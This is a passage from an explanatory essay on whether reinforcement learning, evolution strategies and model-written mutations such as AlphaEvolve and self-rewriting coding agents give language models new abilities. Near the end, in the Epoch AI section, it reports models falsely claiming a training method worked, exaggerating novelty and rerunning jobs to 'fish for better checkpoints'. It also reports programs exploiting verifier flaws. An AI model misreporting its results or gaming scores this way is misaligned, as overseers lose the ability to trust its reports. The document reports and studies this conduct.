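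A large k also makes a model more likely to reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it solved, and for five of six on AIME. The results for programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, followed the same pattern.

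They also tested a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions (distillation). The distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model at every k. The same base model could evidently learn to solve more problems, but it needed examples it didn't produce itself.

Several results from 2026 also suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained version solved all 29 within 64 tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a model with 14 billion weights whose first-try score rose by 2.1 percentage points, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries (pass@64) fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Factual recall shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026),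 reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling trivia answers, but their lead over the untrained versions narrowed as the number of tries approached 256.

The most detailed comparison is by Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who examined 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. All of them had started from models that already reasoned at length. Yang divided each gain in first-try score into three parts:

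- finishing, which means answering before the length limit cuts the model off
- reliability, which means being right more often once it has finished
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse cases

Under tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough room, nearly all the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After further sampling and reading, only five still seemed to be beyond the starting model. Yang then looked for the steps that had made trained models right where the starting model usually went wrong. All 26 such steps also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts, though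 it often failed to carry them through.

Yang's definition of reach is strict, since a problem doesn't count if the starting model hit its length limit even once. Yang, like Yue and colleagues, studied public models of modest size, so their results don't show what longer training does to larger ones. But on ordinary mathematics problems, the evidence that training amplifies existing abilities is strong.

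### Problems just beyond the base model

Evidence for new abilities comes mainly from longer training and from training on problems chosen to be slightly too hard. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer than usual, reportedly solved some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling, according to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Yang examined a later version, ProRL v2, among other models and found that, at the length limit used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing its answers within that limit. It is therefore unclear whether long training alone is enough to produce new abilities.

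The difficulty of the problems seems to matter more. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a small model on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what it had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised first-try scores but not pass@128. When they trained it on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42%. Training on problems far beyond its range brought no such gain.

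They found a similar threshold for unfamiliar settings, such as arithmetic about a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to the new setting when 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not when 0.1% or less did.

Abdulsalam and colleagues observed a model developing new steps. They pretrained it on an artificial language in which certain strings shorten to single letters. If "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then rewarded the model for reducing long strings to the right letter within a length limit. Some strings needed more single steps than the limit allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After the reward training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries. It had learned to go straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused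 such combined steps on new problems.

The same method worked when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits. Four levels had problems too long to solve step by step. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at these levels within 16 tries. Before, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 tries. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut that no example had demonstrated and no training problem had required.

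This is better evidence of something new than a higher score would be, because the researchers could inspect every step. However, these problems were hard because of the length limit, and the pretrained model might have solved more of them with a longer one. The trained model learned a more compact way to do what the pretrained model could already do piece by piece, as people do when they learn algebra.

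*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested how much the starting model matters. Small models first learned two operations on a five-digit string: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. They could do each almost perfectly. Some were then given 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning on combined problems, which rewarded only fully correct solutions.

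| Model | Worked examples of combinations | First-try score before | First-try score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | none | 0% | 47.6% |
| | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% |

Without worked examples, two of the three models learned nothing, although they knew both parts of the solution. The third, Gemma, did learn, but when Qu checked the training problems, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 tries. Selection therefore had some correct answers to build on, though possibly as few as six in 128,000 attempts.

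People can also supply correct solutions that a model rarely or never finds itself. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 tries, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base model's, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. Part of the gain came from the teacher, since the new approaches came from outside the model. A more informative reward may also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that models can learn behaviours they almost never showed before if the reward is correct and gives frequent enough feedback.

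These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. On problems that pretraining covered well, reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities the base model already has. On slightly harder problems, it can combine known steps into procedures that the base model almost never completed. On problems where every attempt fails and nothing else is rewarded, it has no effect, like selection in the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU.

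### Random changes to the weights

In reinforcement learning the model's attempts vary by chance, but a gradient still calculates how to change the weights. Evolution strategies remove the gradient too. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion of them. In each round, the program made 30 copies of the model, added a different set of small random numbers to each copy's weights, and scored the copies on the task. It then updated the original:

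new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random changes)

The scores in the formula are relative to the average, so the original moves towards the changes that helped and away from those that hurt. The method blends all the copies, whereas natural selection lets the best ones reproduce. But the variation is still blind, and only the scores guide the search.

The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Each method used the same number of training evaluations.

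| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

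The smallest model almost never succeeded at first, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reinforce. A random change to the weights alters all of a model's answers at once, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that this can produce copies that succeed where the original hardly ever does. Evolution strategies therefore depend less on the answers the model already gives, though they still depend on there being better models with similar weights.

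The size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) notes that most of its study used one dataset and didn't closely examine how models deteriorate as training continues. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that evolution strategies and GRPO reach similar accuracy but change the weights differently. Gan and Isola found that much of the gain from both GRPO and their own random guessing came from putting answers in the required format.

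### Why so few copies are enough

It is surprising that 30 copies are enough. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights at most. *Hyper-ES* (2026) shows that with any practical number of copies, the search still moves almost entirely in useless directions. In the simplest case, where the score depends evenly on one direction and not at all on the others, averaging over N copies of a model with d weights gives about

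√(d / N)

units of useless movement for each unit of useful movement. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, that is about 15,000 to one.

Such a step can still raise the score if the useless movement does no harm. Random search looked hopeless in an earlier calculation that compared it with a gradient step of the same length, but here the random step can be thousands of times longer because a pretrained model tolerates small random changes to most of its weights. Gan and Isola also cite evidence that only a few directions matter for adapting such a model to a task, including an experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to just 13 numbers. But *Hyper-ES* warns that the useless movement accumulates over many rounds and makes training unstable. The accumulated movement could also damage abilities that the score doesn't measure.

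Evolution strategies also need usable differences between the copies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training stalls below a certain number of copies, because hardly any of them carry a useful signal. That number depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between the copies. GRPO has much the same difficulty when all eight answers in a group are wrong.

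Random changes can work without pretraining, but they need far more copies of the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a language model that computes only with whole numbers and learned to predict text from scratch through evolution strategies. This was feasible only with very large populations of copies.

### The starting point's share of the credit

Gan and Isola used a much simpler network to find out what pretraining contributes. The network's task was to continue a curve. They made 1,000 different random changes to its weights and tested each changed version on a straight line. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected the shape the network drew, and no version came close to continuing the line correctly. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, which left little room for improvement. After pretraining on many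 kinds of curve, different changes produced different plausible continuations, some of them nearly right.

They compare this to the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution favours genomes that let an animal adapt quickly during its life. They also suggest that improvements lie so close to the pretrained weights because pretraining finds weights that do fairly well on many tasks at once, so a small change can improve performance on one task at the expense of others.

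*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models. It tried 300 random changes to each, kept the 20 that scored best on school mathematics problems, and tested those 20 on new problems. At least some of the improvements held up in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did, so many of the apparent successes were luck. The proposed explanation is that random changes succeed when the region of weights that produces a behaviour is wide. This nearly restates the result, unless researchers can measure the width independently and predict in which models the search will fail.

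Improvement requires both the pretrained start and the search, so the credit can't be divided into percentages. But researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. Yue and colleagues ran six reinforcement learning algorithms from the same starting model. On new problems similar to the training set, the trained models' first-try scores were all 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Qu kept the algorithm fixed and changed what the model had learned beforehand, and final scores for Qwen3-1.7B ranged from 0% to 98.8%.

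In these experiments, the starting point mattered far more than the choice of search. Pretraining starts these searches close to the target, as regeneration does in Chatterjee and colleagues' model. The searches' success is good evidence that selection can improve an existing language model, but weak evidence that it could have found the same abilities from random weights.

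## AlphaEvolve and its successors: evolution with variations written by a model

A pretrained model can be the starting point of a search, and it can also supply the changes in a search for something else, such as a better computer program. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which keeps a store of programs, has a language model rewrite them, and selects among the results by score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up study, describes a loop that "mimics natural selection". The main difference from biological evolution is that the mutations come from a model trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics.

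### One turn of the loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain what the user has to provide. The user writes a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes the verifier. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from the store, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user wants to add.
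3. A language model replies with edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model for most of the volume and a stronger, slower one for occasional better ideas.
4. The verifier runs the edited program, starting with easy tests and going on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
5. The new program goes into the store with its score.

The rules for choosing parents have to balance improving the best programs against keeping a variety of others. AlphaEvolve combines two older techniques. One keeps good programs of many different kinds, and the other divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. Both protect programs that score poorly now but might lead to better ones.

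In mathematics, the evolved program is often a method of searching for the answer rather than the answer itself. Each program starts from the best answer found so far and has a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to try to improve it. Early programs tend to make large gains from a poor starting answer, and later ones make fine adjustments.

### What AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems that involve finding an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering the bound on a problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, beating the record of 592.

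AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, where the entries can be complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a general method that took fewer and could also be applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method saves about 2% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's each time it is applied to a further level of blocks.

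The number of multiplications is a poor guide for a search because it is a whole number that rarely changes. So the verifier ran each program from several random starts and also measured how often it reached its lowest number of multiplications. Programs could then score higher by becoming more reliable, even before any had set a record. The improved program took 15 mutations to develop.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another program sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

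### How much the loop contributes

Novikov and colleagues ran an ablation on matrix multiplication, removing one component at a time and comparing the results. One version removed evolution by always giving the model the original program, so no improvement could build on another. Another version used only a small language model. Both did clearly worse than the full system, as did versions that left background information out of the prompt or let the model change only one function. Removing evolution also worsened results on the problem of touching spheres.

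Both the loop and the model therefore matter, but the ablations don't show how a mutation written by a model compares with a random one. Comparing AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an older Google system, gives some idea of how much the quality of the proposals matters. FunSearch used small models and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the model can't account for the whole difference.

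Later researchers asked whether the search needs to be so complex. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two very simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem to spend on models from the same family. The first simple method repeatedly asked the model to write a program from scratch and took the best result, which matched or beat ShinkaEvolve's on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

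This is weaker evidence against evolution than it sounds, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. All three methods also fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the problem of touching spheres, reaching 402 to 438 compared with its 593, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert help.

How people stated the problem made a bigger difference than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

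*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested a very simple form of cumulative selection. The method keeps only the best program so far, asks a model for 64 or 512 edits to it, and replaces the program if an edited version scores at least as well. With small open models, it beat repeated sampling from the original program at packing circles and got the best single result on Erdős's problem. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, the methods did about equally well.

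| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Keeping only the best | Best earlier published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.635863 | 2.635983 | 2.635983 (ThetaEvolve) |
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380923 | 0.380898 | 0.380876 (TTT-Discover) |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.158 | 1.110 | 1.21 (Hyra) |

The new circle record beats the old one by less than one part in a hundred million, so the methods may have reached the limit of that problem. TTT-Discover, one of the strongest successors of 2026, also trains the model during the search. It produced a program for graphics chips that ran over 15% faster than the best human version, according to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*. Its lead on Erdős's problem may come as much from a larger model as from the extra training. When Beck and colleagues switched to a newer model, their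 result improved to 0.380882.

They also tried updating the model's weights with evolution strategies. This raised the average score of the programs it wrote but lowered the best score, which is the only one that matters in a search for a record.

Taken together, these experiments support keeping partial successes, but not most of the elaborate rules for choosing among them.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

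*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The agent's own program is code, so it can edit itself. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving the change was an improvement, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

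The search began with one simple agent and produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds. In each round, a parent agent examined records of its own failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new agent then attempted programming tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring were the most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance. The language model's weights never changed.

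The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the original and evolved SWE-bench agents other language models:

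| Language model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The improvements carried over to other models, so the search had found more than tricks that worked for one. But the gain ranged from 10 to 40.5 percentage points, depending on which model used the new tools.

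Eighty variants were enough, compared with an average of 12.2 million genomes in the successful Avida experiment. As in Avida, the line leading to the best agent included steps that lowered the score, in rounds 4 and 56. Zhang and colleagues' version without the archive did worse, but it always continued from its latest working agent, even after a bad change, so the comparison doesn't show that an archive beats the simpler rule of keeping the best agent so far.

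Scores from a search like this also need checking on new tasks, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent's score appeared to have risen from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full set, the gain was 16.5 points.

Later systems let evolution change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, a procedure that stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

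### Searching for a new training method

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the tools around a model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a better way to train language models. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Researchers had published SDPO recently, and the models had never seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPU-hours) and no internet access.

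GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous interpretation, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did.

This search was harder than AlphaEvolve's for several reasons, one of which is that each trial took more compute. Beck and colleagues' circle-packing record took 7,168 programs and about 36 GPU-hours, most of it spent on writing the programs. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for almost 600,000 programs. If testing a training method takes 10 GPU-hours, the same amount of compute allows only 300 trials.

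The scores were also noisy. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. If results vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's mean. The models' reasoning showed they recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

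A good idea can also score badly until someone implements it well. Fable 5.1, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, started to implement the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. GPT-6 Astra, which also seemed to have memorised the paper, did better but still fell short of the published result. So even when a model's training data includes a good design, the model's first implementations may score too low for the search to continue developing them.

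Finally, the score covered only part of the task. No automatic check could determine whether a method was new, and both models exaggerated the novelty of their methods in their write-ups, so people had to examine the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents now make progress, from the rest of AI research.

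Epoch AI's test doesn't isolate the effect of an evolutionary loop, because the models themselves chose what to try next. It also used only one human method as the standard. But its results fit the pattern in AI research at Google, where AlphaEvolve's clearest successes were in speeding up existing calculations, an improvement that a computer can measure directly.

### Mathematics from a single prompt

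On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups. The model had therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful chat service. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

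Nobody had to maintain a population of proofs and breed from the best. That would have been difficult anyway, because a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof and gives no credit for one that is nearly right. Most proof problems therefore offer an evolutionary search no intermediate rewards, as in the Avida experiment where only EQU earned a reward.

Even with a single prompt, a model that reasons for hours can try an approach, abandon it and build on a partial result. It decides what to keep using its own judgement instead of an outside score, and training by reward on earlier problems can improve that judgement. The model probably now does some of the searching that the loop used to do.

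### When good proposals make the loop unnecessary

A calculation shows why better proposals reduce the need for selection between attempts. Suppose a solution requires 15 changes in order, like the 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's matrix program, and each proposed change has the same chance of being right. A model can propose all 15 at once and start again if any is wrong, or a verifier can confirm each change before the model proposes the next.

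| Chance that a change is right | Complete attempts needed, on average | Single changes needed if the verifier confirms each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10^15 | 150 |
| 1 in 2 | about 33,000 | 30 |
| 9 in 10 | about 5 | about 17 |

Keeping partial successes makes an otherwise impossible task easy for a weak model. A strong model needs five complete attempts, containing 75 changes, compared with 17 single changes if partial successes are kept. But the complete attempts can run at the same time and need no score for partial solutions. This could explain why plain sampling did so well in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, and why OpenAI's model didn't need an outside loop on so many problems.

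The loop may still be useful, because a stronger model also makes longer problems worth attempting. If those problems take 150 changes instead of 15, even a 90% chance of getting each change right gives only one complete success in about seven million attempts. We can't tell from OpenAI's release how much a loop would have added, because most of the results came from one prompt and the release includes no comparison with an evolutionary search on the remaining 91% of problems.

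### What directed variation changes

In the original argument, mutations arise without regard to whether they help, so evolution needs large populations and a lot of time. When a language model writes the changes, a much larger share of them are useful, so how rarely random mutations help is a poor guide to how long the search will take. A model can also suggest promising changes where gradient descent has no gradient to compute, as in the text of a program.

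*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* uses the theory that knowledge grows through blind variation and selective retention to argue that training by verified rewards is still a process of selection. That is reasonable if "blind" means only that nobody knows beforehand which attempt will succeed. But AlphaEvolve's variations are not blind in the way mutations are, because they draw on what people have already discovered. Its success, like that of reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, is therefore weak evidence of what an unguided search would find.

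Even when the model makes good proposals, the search still has to identify which ones work. Because the verifier quickly discards mistakes, AlphaEvolve can use a model that is often wrong. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. If the check is slow, the search gets few trials, and if it is noisy, the search may keep changes that scored well by chance.

The check also has to measure the right thing, because a search can exploit a flaw in it instead of solving the problem. Beck and colleagues had to add checks to their verifiers after programs scored points without solving the task, a more direct failure than the misleading rewards in the maze experiments. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions, so a verifier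 that runs in a second may still take a long time to write.
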